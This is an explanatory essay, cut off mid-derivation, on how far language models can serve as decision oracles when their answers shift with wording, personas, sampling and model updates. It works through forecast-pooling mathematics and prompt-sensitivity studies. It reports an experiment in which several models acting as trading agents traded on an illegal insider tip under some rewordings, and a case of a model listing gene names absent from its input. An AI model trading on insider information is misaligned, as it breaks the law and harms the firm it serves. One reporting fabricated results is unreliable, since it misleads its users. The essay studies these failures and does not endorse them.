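# Are language models useful as oracles for decisions when their answers vary with prompts and persona settings?

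## What it means to consult a language model on a decision

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. People and organisations use them as oracles, meaning sources they consult for answers to use in a decision. But one model can give different answers to the same question. Its answer may shift when the asker rewords the question, when the company running the service changes instructions that the asker never sees, when the model takes on a different character, when its developer trains it further, or because the software picks words partly at random. Whether such a source is still useful depends on how large these shifts are, whether models from different developers make the same mistakes, and what their answers add to the judgment of human experts.

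Suppose a company board must decide whether to launch a new product with a first-year sales target of 100,000 units. The board asks a language model how likely the product is to meet its target and whether the company should launch it.

### How an answer arises

Most of what shapes the reply happens before the board types anything. In pretraining, the developer (the firm that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) trains it to continue documents such as books, news articles, program code and forum threads. Doing this well takes knowledge of the world and some grasp of the people who write and appear in the documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. The model can continue a politician's speech, a quarrel between two forum users, or a memo by a cautious economist or an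 eager sales director. Nothing in pretraining marks one of these voices as the model's own.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer supplies dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. Marks and colleagues suggest that this mainly refines one of the model's many personas, which then answers when nobody has set another. They are unsure how complete this account is. Some post-training shapes manner and values directly. RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes methods for giving the model a stable base persona that underlies every conversation. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the assistant by default expresses uncertainty in everyday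 words and gives percentages only on request, so a board that wants a probability has to ask for one.

The system prompt comes next, and is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It can set a tone, supply facts, restrict topics or assign a persona, and users often cannot see it. The deploying company may be the developer itself, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, or a customer that builds its own product on the model. Anthropic calls such customers operators, and says its model Claude has to weigh requests from operators, users and Anthropic itself. Under OpenAI's rules, its own instructions override the customer's, which override the user's.

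One of OpenAI's examples shows what the customer can change. A user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. By default, the assistant should decline to take a side and offer several perspectives. If the customer has told it to answer from an opponent's viewpoint, it should say no and give arguments. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know anyone has overridden the default. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never deliberately using system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products. It encourages customers to do the same but does not require it. The board may therefore get different answers from ChatGPT and a consultancy's chatbot that runs on the same model.

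The user controls the user prompt, which includes the question and any figures, documents and opinions supplied with it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a prompt determines which information becomes prominent and what kind of task the model treats the input as posing, so new wording shifts answers in a particular direction rather than just making them vary at random. The experiments used three small models and reading tasks, which are very different from sales forecasting, but the idea transfers easily enough. For example, "What could stop us selling 100,000 units?" and "Can we sell 100,000 units?" concern the same event, but the first steers the reply towards obstacles.

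Users do not control the whole input. Saved preferences and memories of earlier chats can feed into it, so two directors who ask the same question may submit different text. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may cut older messages from a long conversation without the user noticing. Those could include the market figures a director pasted in at the start. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that later replies in a conversation tend to cohere with the first one, even if some superficial feature of the prompt produced it. Asking again in the same conversation is therefore a poor check, and a fair repetition requires a new conversation.

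The last step is sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature, *T*, governs how random the choice is: the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next word of the launch advice is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. At *T* = 1 the board reads "yes" six times in ten. At *T* = 0.5 the chance of "yes" rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the likelier word. A board that asks once sees one word and no trace of the split behind it. (The 0.6 describes the choice of a word, and is not an estimate of the product's chances.)

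Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same reply twice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which occasionally changes which of two close candidates the model picks. The lab names varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main cause in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting altogether, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models.

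Much of this can also change between board meetings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company rewrote one ChatGPT model's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational. Between 10 January and 4 February it also shortened another model's reasoning time, accidentally lowered one setting, and then restored that setting. In March it retired a family of models and automatically moved existing conversations to successor models. A director who reopened an old chat to check the forecast would have been questioning a different model. Lin concludes that evidence about a model's consistency expires with each new version.

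### Facts, forecasts and recommendations

How much it matters that a model's answers vary with prompts and personas depends on the kind of question. The height of a dam does not depend on who asks or why, so if a model gives 180 metres under one wording and 210 under another, at least one answer is wrong. OpenAI's rule for its assistant is that the factual part of a reply to an objective question should not depend on the phrasing.

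A forecast is about something nobody can look up yet. Two forecasters who put the product's chances at 40% and 70% may both have reasoned well from different information, and the eventual sales figure won't prove either of them wrong, since events with a 40% chance happen often. New evidence should change a forecast, but reordering the prompt's sentences or making the persona friendlier should not, because neither adds evidence. If the model goes from 40% to 70% after such a change, the board has learned only that the model is sensitive to it.

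Some variation in recommendations is desirable, because the right choice depends on the asker's stakes as well as the forecast. Suppose the company gains 4 million if the product meets its target and loses 6 million if it does not. Launching breaks even at the probability *p* for which 4*p* = 6(1 − *p*), which is 60%. A second company with the same prospects would lose only 1 million, so it breaks even at 20%. Given the same forecast of 50%, a good adviser tells the first company to hold back and the second to launch. A shift in the forecast changes the decision only if it crosses the break-even probability. If rewording moves the forecast from 65% to 80%, the first company still launches, but a smaller shift from 65% to 55% reverses its decision.

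Advice can legitimately change with goals and stakes, but other things can change it too. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied questions with no correct answer and separated two influences on a model's advice: the preference the user has expressed, and the side the model picks when it has to choose. The balance between them differed sharply among the six models studied, which the researchers attributed to training. Neither influence depends on what a launch would gain or lose. A director who writes "I'm inclined to go ahead" gives the model no information about demand, so if the advice then shifts towards launching, it is repeating the director's preference to the board. A more capable model could still have this problem, because part of the answer is a choice between values. As OpenAI puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".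 The board can at least ask for the forecast and the recommendation separately, and supply the stakes itself.

### Stability, accuracy and added information

An oracle can be useful or not in three separate respects. Stability means the same question gets the same answer. Accuracy means the source is right more often than the alternative, which for the board might be its own sales department. Added information means the answer improves on what the decision-maker already has.

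The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the product meets its target and a 20% chance that a rival launches first. If the product meets its target and the rival does not launch first, the squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for a Brier score of 0.065. If the product had missed its target, the first squared gap would have been 0.7² = 0.49 and the score 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything. One surprise can give a sensible forecaster a poor score, so a comparison needs many questions.

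The score helps to distinguish stability from accuracy. If an event's true chance is *p* and a source states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for being off, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Suppose the product's true chance is 70%. One source answers 40% every time, so its expected score is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. Another wavers between 60% and 80% depending on the phrasing, so its expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The wavering source fails the test of stability but is the better forecaster. Lin illustrates the opposite failure, stability without accuracy, with a clinical thermometer that returns the same maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water, which tells us very little about the water.

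Accuracy does not guarantee added information either. If the board pastes in a market study that puts the chance at 55% and the model returns 55%, the figure may be accurate, but the board already had it. A less accurate source can add more. A shop's buyer who generally forecasts sales badly may know that a competitor is about to cut its prices, and the board would benefit from adjusting for that. Opinion pools, which are rules for combining several judgments into one, such as a weighted average, are meant to make use of differences in what the sources know.

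### Does the model have an answer of its own?

People come to the evidence with two opposed expectations. The first is that a source whose answer depends on the phrasing has no answer of its own. Lin argues something similar about personality tests: when details as slight as the labels on the response options change the result, researchers may be measuring whatever the prompt's wording evokes rather than a lasting trait. Low reliability also limits how well a measure can predict anything, because its correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If a test's scores correlate at only 0.40 from one occasion to the next, a single reading can correlate with anything else at no more than about 0.63, though averaging repeated readings can raise that limit. The persona account also gives this view some support. If the model can voice both the cautious economist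 and the sales director, it is not obvious why the default assistant's 55% should count as what the model "really" estimates.

The second expectation starts from the fact that human experts vary too and are still worth consulting. Two analysts may disagree, and one analyst may give a different figure on Friday than on Monday. Boards still hire them, because advisers are useful if they are right more often than the alternative. Lin notes that even on a well-validated personality questionnaire, scores taken eight weeks apart correlate at 0.76 to 0.84, though people describing themselves are doing something different from experts judging a market. Someone who takes this view can also accept that the model has no opinion and still consult it, as they would a barometer.

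Lin argues that sensitivity to trivial features of a prompt has no direct parallel in the measurement of people, and an analyst whose forecast changed with the punctuation of the question would soon be dismissed. But the claim that a model has "no answer of its own" may be too strong. Pradhan and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of three models which side each would take if it had to choose, even where its advice simply followed the user, though they studied contested questions and not forecasts. The two views disagree more fundamentally about what should count against the model. On the first view, a forecast that moves from 55% to 65% with the wording is disqualified, because the board chose the answer by choosing the words. On the second, the board should weigh that ten-point variation against the errors of whatever forecast it would otherwise have used.

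## What the mathematics says about averaging opinions that share errors

Averaging is the natural remedy when a source's answers vary, but how much it helps depends on why they vary and which errors they share.

### Variation between wordings and between samples

Suppose the board writes its question about the sales target in five ways that mean the same thing, and puts each version to the model many times, always in a new conversation. The average answers to the five versions are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Around each of these averages, sampling scatters the individual answers with a standard deviation of 0.05. The law of total variance separates the effect of the wording from the effect of sampling:

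variance of all answers = variance of the wordings' averages + average variance within a wording

Variance is the mean squared distance from the average, or the square of the standard deviation. The averages for the five wordings lie 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10 from their mean of 0.60, so the variance between wordings is 0.005. The standard deviation within a wording is 0.05, so the variance within a wording is 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0075, and differences between wordings account for two thirds of it.

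A board that repeats one wording of its question can't discover how much the answer depends on the wording. If it happens to choose the wording that averages 0.70 and asks it twenty times, the mean of the answers will usually fall within about 0.02 of 0.70. The answers will look consistent, and the board will have no way to tell from them that another wording would have produced 0.50. Asking twenty different wordings once each is a much better use of the same effort. If the board draws them at random from a large stock with the same spread, the mean of the twenty answers has a variance of 0.0075/20, or about 0.0004. If it draws one wording at random and repeats it twenty times, the variance is 0.005 + 0.0025/20, or about 0.0051.

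If the board asks each wording only once, it cannot separate the effect of wording from the variation between repeated runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used one run per wording when they split the variance of right and wrong answers in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound. The split also differs between tasks, and even between two measures of the same output. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) attribute 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively.

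All of this assumes that the wordings are versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. "Will we sell 100,000 units in the first year?" and "Is 100,000 units a realistic target?" would not meet that requirement, because a target can be realistic even if it will probably be missed.

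### The error that averaging leaves behind

Now suppose that a well-informed estimate, one that made good use of everything anybody could know today, would be 0.40. The model's answers centre on 0.60, so they are 0.20 too high on average. This persistent gap is bias. The mean squared error of a single answer is the squared bias plus the variance:

0.20² + 0.0075 = 0.04 + 0.0075 = 0.0475

If the board averages an unlimited number of answers over all the wordings, it removes the 0.0075 but keeps the 0.04, an error of 0.20. If the true chance is 0.40, averaging improves the expected Brier score only from about 0.288 for a single answer to 0.28, and both are worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. For the company with the 60% break-even point, the averaged answer suggests that the launch would break even, when at 40% it loses 2 million on average.

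Bias on one question need not be bias in general. The model might be 0.20 too high about this launch and 0.20 too low about the next. Over many launches its errors then average out to zero, but repeated questioning improves neither forecast. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, therefore split a model's error into three parts: an overall bias *μ*, an error specific to each question that all of the model's answers to it share, and a residual that differs from answer to answer. If the question-specific error has variance *A* and the residual has variance *B*, the average of *N* independent answers has a mean squared error of

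*μ*² + *A* + *B*/*N*

Only the last term shrinks as *N* grows. The median and the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extremes) have the same limitation, since any error common to all the answers shifts them by the full amount of that error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the terms in 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. In the median model, the question-specific part made up 91% of the error variance. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had had no bias on individual questions, averaging could have reduced it by 74 to 79%. The models were small and medium-sized, and the quantities ranged across many orders of magnitude, so the percentages may be quite different for a leading model and a sales forecast.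 But the same formula applies, so a board that has already asked one source several times has a reason to look for others.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Other sources help to the extent that their errors differ. Take *k* sources that are equally good and have no overall bias, each with error variance *σ*², and let *r* be the error correlation between any two of them. At *r* = 0 one source's error gives no clue to another's, and at *r* = 1 they all make the same error every time. The error of the average is the sum of the *k* errors divided by *k*. Squaring that sum produces *k* terms worth *σ*² each, one per source, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms worth *rσ*² each, one for every ordered pair. Dividing by *k*² gives

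error variance of the average = *σ*² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

An average of *n* fully independent sources would have error variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of opinions:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
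|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

When the errors of a hundred sources have a correlation of 0.7, the sources together are worth less than one and a half independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this equivalence for experts and other information sources, and calls the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to a panel of nine language models and finds that they are worth about two independent votes. Yes-or-no votes have a similar limit. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses a model of majority voting in which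 shared errors keep the committee's error rate above a fixed floor, however many members join.

Human panels have the same problem, often severely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, correlated at 0.60 on average. Some of this agreement comes from accuracy, because two accurate forecasters will also agree with each other. But if the *Time* staff's errors had also correlated at 0.60, the thirteen would have been equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Broomell and Budescu trace such correlations to overlap in the information experts use and the weight they give it, so colleagues who read the same market study add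 less than their number suggests.

### When a less accurate source still helps

The board usually has a forecast already, say from its sales department, and wants to know whether mixing in the model's forecast would improve it. Let *S* be the variance of the department's errors over many launches and *M* the variance of the model's, and suppose that neither is biased overall. Let *C* be the covariance of their errors, which for unbiased sources is the average product of the two. It is positive when they tend to err in the same direction, and it equals their correlation times both standard deviations. If the model gets weight *w* and the department 1 − *w*, then

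pooled error variance = (1 − *w*)²*S* + *w*²*M* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

With no weight on the model, this is just *S*. Raising *w* slightly above zero lowers the first term at a rate of 2*S* and raises the last at a rate of 2*C*, while the middle term barely moves because the square of a small number is tiny. A little weight on the model therefore helps exactly when *C* is smaller than *S*, which is to say when the covariance of the two sources' errors is below the department's own error variance. Calculus gives the best weight:

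*w* = (*S* − *C*) / (*S* + *M* − 2*C*)

The model's own accuracy affects the size of this weight, but the weight is positive whenever *C* is less than *S*, regardless of *M*. A worse forecaster can therefore improve a better one. Suppose the department's error variance is 1 and the model's is 4, so that the model's errors are typically twice as large. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the model is 0.2 and the pooled variance falls to 0.8. If they correlate at 0.25, the best weight is 0.125 and the variance falls only to 0.94. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariance equals the department's error variance of 1, and the model adds nothing. Above 0.5, the best weight is negative, which means moving the forecast away from the model's prediction, and few boards would trust their estimates of these numbers enough to do that.

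Choosing weights from past errors in this way goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They observed that people with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this unwise because "the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information". It might be based on facts left out of the other forecast, or on a different assumption about how the same facts are related, though they warned that the second kind of difference does not always lead to an improvement.

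Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, restate the result for probabilities and Brier scores. They start from an existing forecast *g* and move it a fraction *λ* of the way towards the model's forecast *f*. With *y* for the outcome, coded 0 or 1, the fraction that minimises the expected score is

*λ* = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

where E stands for the average over many questions. The top line is positive when the model tends to disagree downwards where the existing forecast is too high, and upwards where it is too low. In their illustration a prediction market gives a 70% chance that the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, and a model gives 55%. If past questions put *λ* at 0.2, the pooled forecast is 67%. A large disagreement is no recommendation in itself, since a model that disagrees at random has a *λ* near zero or below it.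 Tiwari and colleagues also found the effect in practice: the models they tested forecast worse than the markets and crowds they were added to, and still improved them.

Hogarth's work on choosing experts, which Broomell and Budescu describe, also suggests that adding the people with the best individual records can improve a panel less than adding people who lower its average correlation. But a low correlation can be misleading, because noise lowers it too. Suppose a model and a department both have error variance 1 and their errors correlate at 0.3. If somebody adds unrelated noise of variance 1 to the model's answers, the correlation drops to 0.21. The covariance stays at 0.3, so the condition for using the model is no easier to meet, and the model's answers are less accurate. Raising a model's temperature to make its answers more diverse risks adding noise in this way.

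### Ten people and five models

The board may be choosing between adding more people to a human panel and adding some models to it. If every person and model has an error variance of 1 and no overall bias, ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2 have a pooled error variance of (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 0.28. Five models whose errors correlate at 0.7 have a pooled error variance of (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5, or 0.76, so the models are worse as a separate panel.

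If each model's errors correlate with each person's at only 0.1, the covariance between the two panels' averages is also 0.1. This is below the people's variance of 0.28, so giving the models some weight reduces the variance. The best weight is (0.28 − 0.1)/(0.28 + 0.76 − 0.2), or about 0.21, which lowers the pooled variance to about 0.241. Adding five more people of the same kind instead of the models would lower it to 0.253.

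| Panel | Human-model correlation | Best weight on the models | Pooled error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | – | – | 0.280 |
| 15 people | – | – | 0.253 |
| 10 people and 1 model | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.250 |
| 10 people and 5 models | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.241 |
| 10 people and unlimited models | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.238 |
| 10 people and 5 models | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.270 |
| 10 people and 5 models | 0.3 | 0 | 0.280 |

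Adding one model provides most of the benefit and does slightly better than adding five more people. The other four models add little because they mostly repeat the first. The models' weight also matters a good deal. If the board averages all fifteen members equally, the models get a third of the weight and the variance is 0.253, the same as for fifteen people. If it gives the two panels equal weight, the variance rises to 0.31, which is worse than not asking the models.

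The result is most sensitive to the correlation between people and models. Adding the models helps more than adding five people only while this correlation is below about 0.14, and the models stop helping at 0.28. At 0.3 the best weight for the models is slightly negative, so a board that rules out negative weights should leave them out. Even a correlation this low makes the models unhelpful because averaging ten people has already cancelled most of their individual errors, and what remains is largely the error they share. A model could correlate with each person at 0.3, when the people correlate with each other at 0.2, by exaggerating that shared error. This might well happen if the model learned from what similar people had written.

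The same model could be very useful to a smaller panel. One person working alone has an error variance of 1, and averaging that person's estimate equally with that of a single model correlated at 0.3 reduces the variance to 0.65. With these figures, models at 0.3 help any panel of fewer than eight people. They also help large panels whose members' errors are strongly correlated. If the ten people's errors correlated at 0.6, their pooled variance would be 0.64. Adding the five models at a human-model correlation of 0.3 would cut it to about 0.50, while adding five more people would cut it only to 0.63. Given the figures that Broomell and Budescu list, 0.6 may be closer to the correlation in many expert panels than the 0.2 of the main example.

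In at least one neighbouring field, models' errors have been found to be more similar to each other than to a human's. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) examines statistical models that predict how much work a software project will take. In one of its datasets, the models' errors correlate at 0.92 on average with each other, but at only 0.31 to 0.34 with the errors of a human estimate.

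### What happens when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the people and the models are all equally skilled. If the models' error variance is 2 instead of 1 and the correlations stay the same, the best weight on the models falls to 0.09 and the pooled variance falls only to 0.267, so the board would do better to find five more people. If the models' error variance is 0.5, the best weight is 0.40 and the pooled variance falls to 0.196. Unequal skill also makes the effective number of opinions a less reliable guide, because that formula compares a panel with its typical member. A plain average that includes many weak members can do worse than the best member alone.

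The example also assumes that the correlations are known. Forecasters usually have to estimate them from past errors, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations*. Suppose the board believes that the human-model correlation is 0.1 and gives the models a 21% weight, but the true correlation is 0.3. The pooled variance is then 0.309, and including the models has made the panel worse. Mistakes like this help to explain the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that in early comparisons, weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and ignoring the correlations usually worked better. Ignoring them suits a pool of roughly similar forecasts. It is less safe for a panel of ten people and five models that are near-copies of one another,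 because equal weights give a third of the decision to what is almost a single opinion.

Estimating the correlation between forecasters' errors from yes-or-no events can also understate the benefit of averaging. Suppose two forecasters judge events whose true chance is 50%, and make unrelated errors about that chance with a variance of 0.02. When their forecasts are compared with outcomes coded 0 or 1, the randomness of the outcome adds a shared variance of 0.25 to their errors. The measured errors therefore correlate at 0.25/0.27, or about 0.93, and the formula treats the pair as equivalent to 1.04 opinions. Yet averaging the two forecasts would halve the variance of their avoidable error, from 0.02 to 0.01. The condition for giving a second source weight does not have this problem, because the extra 0.25 is added to both the covariance and the variance and cancels out.

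A single value of *r* describes how pairs of sources behave on average, so it can also understate how often all the sources are wrong together, which may be what a board cares about most. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that all the models in a pool fail on the same question far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from their average pairwise correlation.

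Averaging with weights that sum to one cannot reduce a bias that everybody shares. If people and models are all too optimistic about new products by half a unit on the scale of the example, the squared bias adds 0.25 to the mean squared error of every pooled estimate. The error is then 0.53 for the ten people alone and 0.491 with the five models included, so adding the models reduces it by 7% instead of 14%. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel, which makes adding the models more useful. If the people were half a unit too high and the models half a unit too low, the best weight on the models would be 0.37, and the mean squared error would fall from 0.53 to 0.28.

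Fortuna and Bertalanič found little such cancelling in their main set of Fermi problems, where all 15 models overestimated on average. A bias that is the same on every question is fairly easy to correct. If the board's past launches sold on average 10% less than forecast, the board can lower the next forecast. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction of this type to questions with known answers. It removed the overall bias but did not change the errors specific to each question.

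## Experiments that reword the question or ask it again

The five wordings of the board's question, with averages from 0.50 to 0.70, were only an illustration. To find out how large such differences are, researchers keep the model and the question fixed, change something that should not matter, and compare the answers. They may swap a comma for a semicolon, reorder the options, replace words with synonyms or rewrite the whole text. In other experiments they ask again without changing anything. A model can do well on one kind of experiment and badly on the other. Lin relates the two kinds to established checks on questionnaires. Parallel-forms reliability is whether equivalent forms give the same score, and test-retest reliability is whether the same form gives the same score on another occasion.

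Such experiments are easy to get wrong. Several of the experiments below use wordings that differ slightly in meaning, or do not measure how often the model changes its answer when the wording stays the same.

### Punctuation, labels and order

Changing a single character in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. People often put a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 separators, including commas, line breaks and the signs # and &, while keeping the examples and questions the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B (8B means 8 billion parameters). Larger models were affected too. On a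 test of common-sense questions, the gap was 29 points for the 8B Llama and 40 for the 70B version. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, scoring 79% with the sign @ and 33% with a question mark.

The gap between the best and worst separators exaggerates what a typical user would experience, and it grows with the number of separators tried. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 separators with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of that variance. A user who picked a separator at random would usually have scored near the average, but would have had no warning about the question mark. Su and colleagues found that telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect partly fixes the problem, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14 points.

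Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, counted changed decisions instead of comparing scores. An earlier study had asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and had reported moral preferences much like those of people. Oh and Demberg gave Llama-2-7B the same 50,000 scenarios but labelled the two options (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2. The model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. It was largely choosing by label, and with the new labels nearly all its valid answers were (B). In the earlier study, choosing Case 1 also meant sparing the larger group, the elderly or the pets in about three quarters of the relevant scenarios, so a model that usually answered "Case 1" appeared to favor those groups.

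Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested four models on reworded versions. The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B, changed 20% of its answers when only the labels changed to (A) and (B), and 11% when "Respond with one word only" became "Can you respond with one word only?" Only 13% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt, compared with 1.3% for Llama-3-8B. These numbers somewhat overstate the effect of wording, because the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and some answers would have changed anyway. One version also asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which is arguably a different question. The models answered accurately across the rewordings when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them. Their answers changed mainly in dilemmas, where one consideration competes with another, as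 is usually the case in a launch decision.

The order in which a question names two items can lead a model to an answer that contradicts its own figures. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open-weight models to compare pairs of things, such as two rivers by length, in both orders, and asked separately for the figures. The models often picked the river that was shorter by their own figures. Order influenced their answers more than the items' fame did, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to pick. The largest models, at 32B parameters, relied more on their figures, and models of every size did so when they reasoned in writing before answering. A board comparing two products would do well to ask for the sales estimates before asking for the comparison.

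### Different words for the same case

Rewriting whole sentences can have even larger effects. Researchers had seven models act as stock-trading agents in a simulation, working for a firm close to bankruptcy, and sent them an illegal tip about a merger. They wrote 36 variations of the scenario with different names, punctuation, formatting or sentences, and ran each one 300 times at a temperature of 0.7. Four models, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B, often traded on the tip. Three of them never did so under one version but did so in 70 to 88% of runs under another. Changing the firm's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised Llama's rate from 43% to 88%. With 300 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of even ten points.

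The researchers also repeated the original scenario in six batches of 300 runs. The rates differed far less between batches than between rewrites, so each version had a fairly stable rate of its own. Some rewrites changed minor figures, such as a loss of 8% instead of 7%, but changes that small should hardly affect a decision to break the law. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip under every version. They may be this consistent only about acts that their developers trained them to refuse, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a sales forecast.

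In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) compared repeating a prompt with rewording it. She gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistical results on gene activity in lung tumours and lymph nodes. The models had to pick the 20 of 127 borderline genes that were most likely to be real findings. She ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, and the lists hardly changed from run to run. But GPT-5.2's lists for two wordings of the task shared about 17 of their 20 genes, and Gemini 3's shared only about 3. Claude Opus 4.5 returned the same list for both wordings.

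Claude's lack of change does not show that it was the most reliable model, because the two wordings differed in emphasis, as Riasat acknowledges. The first told the models to use both the size of the effect and the strength of the statistical evidence. The second told them to go primarily by size and to use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows instructions might well return a new list, so Gemini's change could be correct behaviour and Claude's lack of change a fault. In another ranking task with the same table, Claude's answers were stable but useless, because it consistently returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

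In medicine, rewording that should be harmless could change a diagnosis. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded questions from a medical examination for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several models trained on medical text. The models mostly coped with synonyms but often failed when he rearranged the sentences. Those trained on medical text were fragile too. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the vocabulary changed, it kept the diagnosis but ignored the required answer format. When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. However, most of these models are old, and the software that produced the synonyms was not always reliable. One example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

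Typing errors are more common than either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 on 100 questions with keyboard errors added at a rate of 10%. Accuracy fell by an average of 15 points in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. This was the largest fall of any leading system in the comparison. The standard mode was about as accurate on clean text and lost less accuracy when errors were added. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic word problems and least on yes-or-no reading questions, perhaps because one misread word can spoil a whole calculation. However, text with that many errors may be missing information, so a fall in accuracy does not show the same weakness as a changed answer to a clean paraphrase.

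### How a rewording could change the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a mechanism. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and recalculates the list in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. Two wordings of a question produce two hidden states, **h**₀ and **h**₁. Let *π* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the two states are close together, calculus gives an approximation for the change in its logarithm:

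log *π*(**h**₁) − log *π*(**h**₀) ≈ **g** · (**h**₁ − **h**₀)

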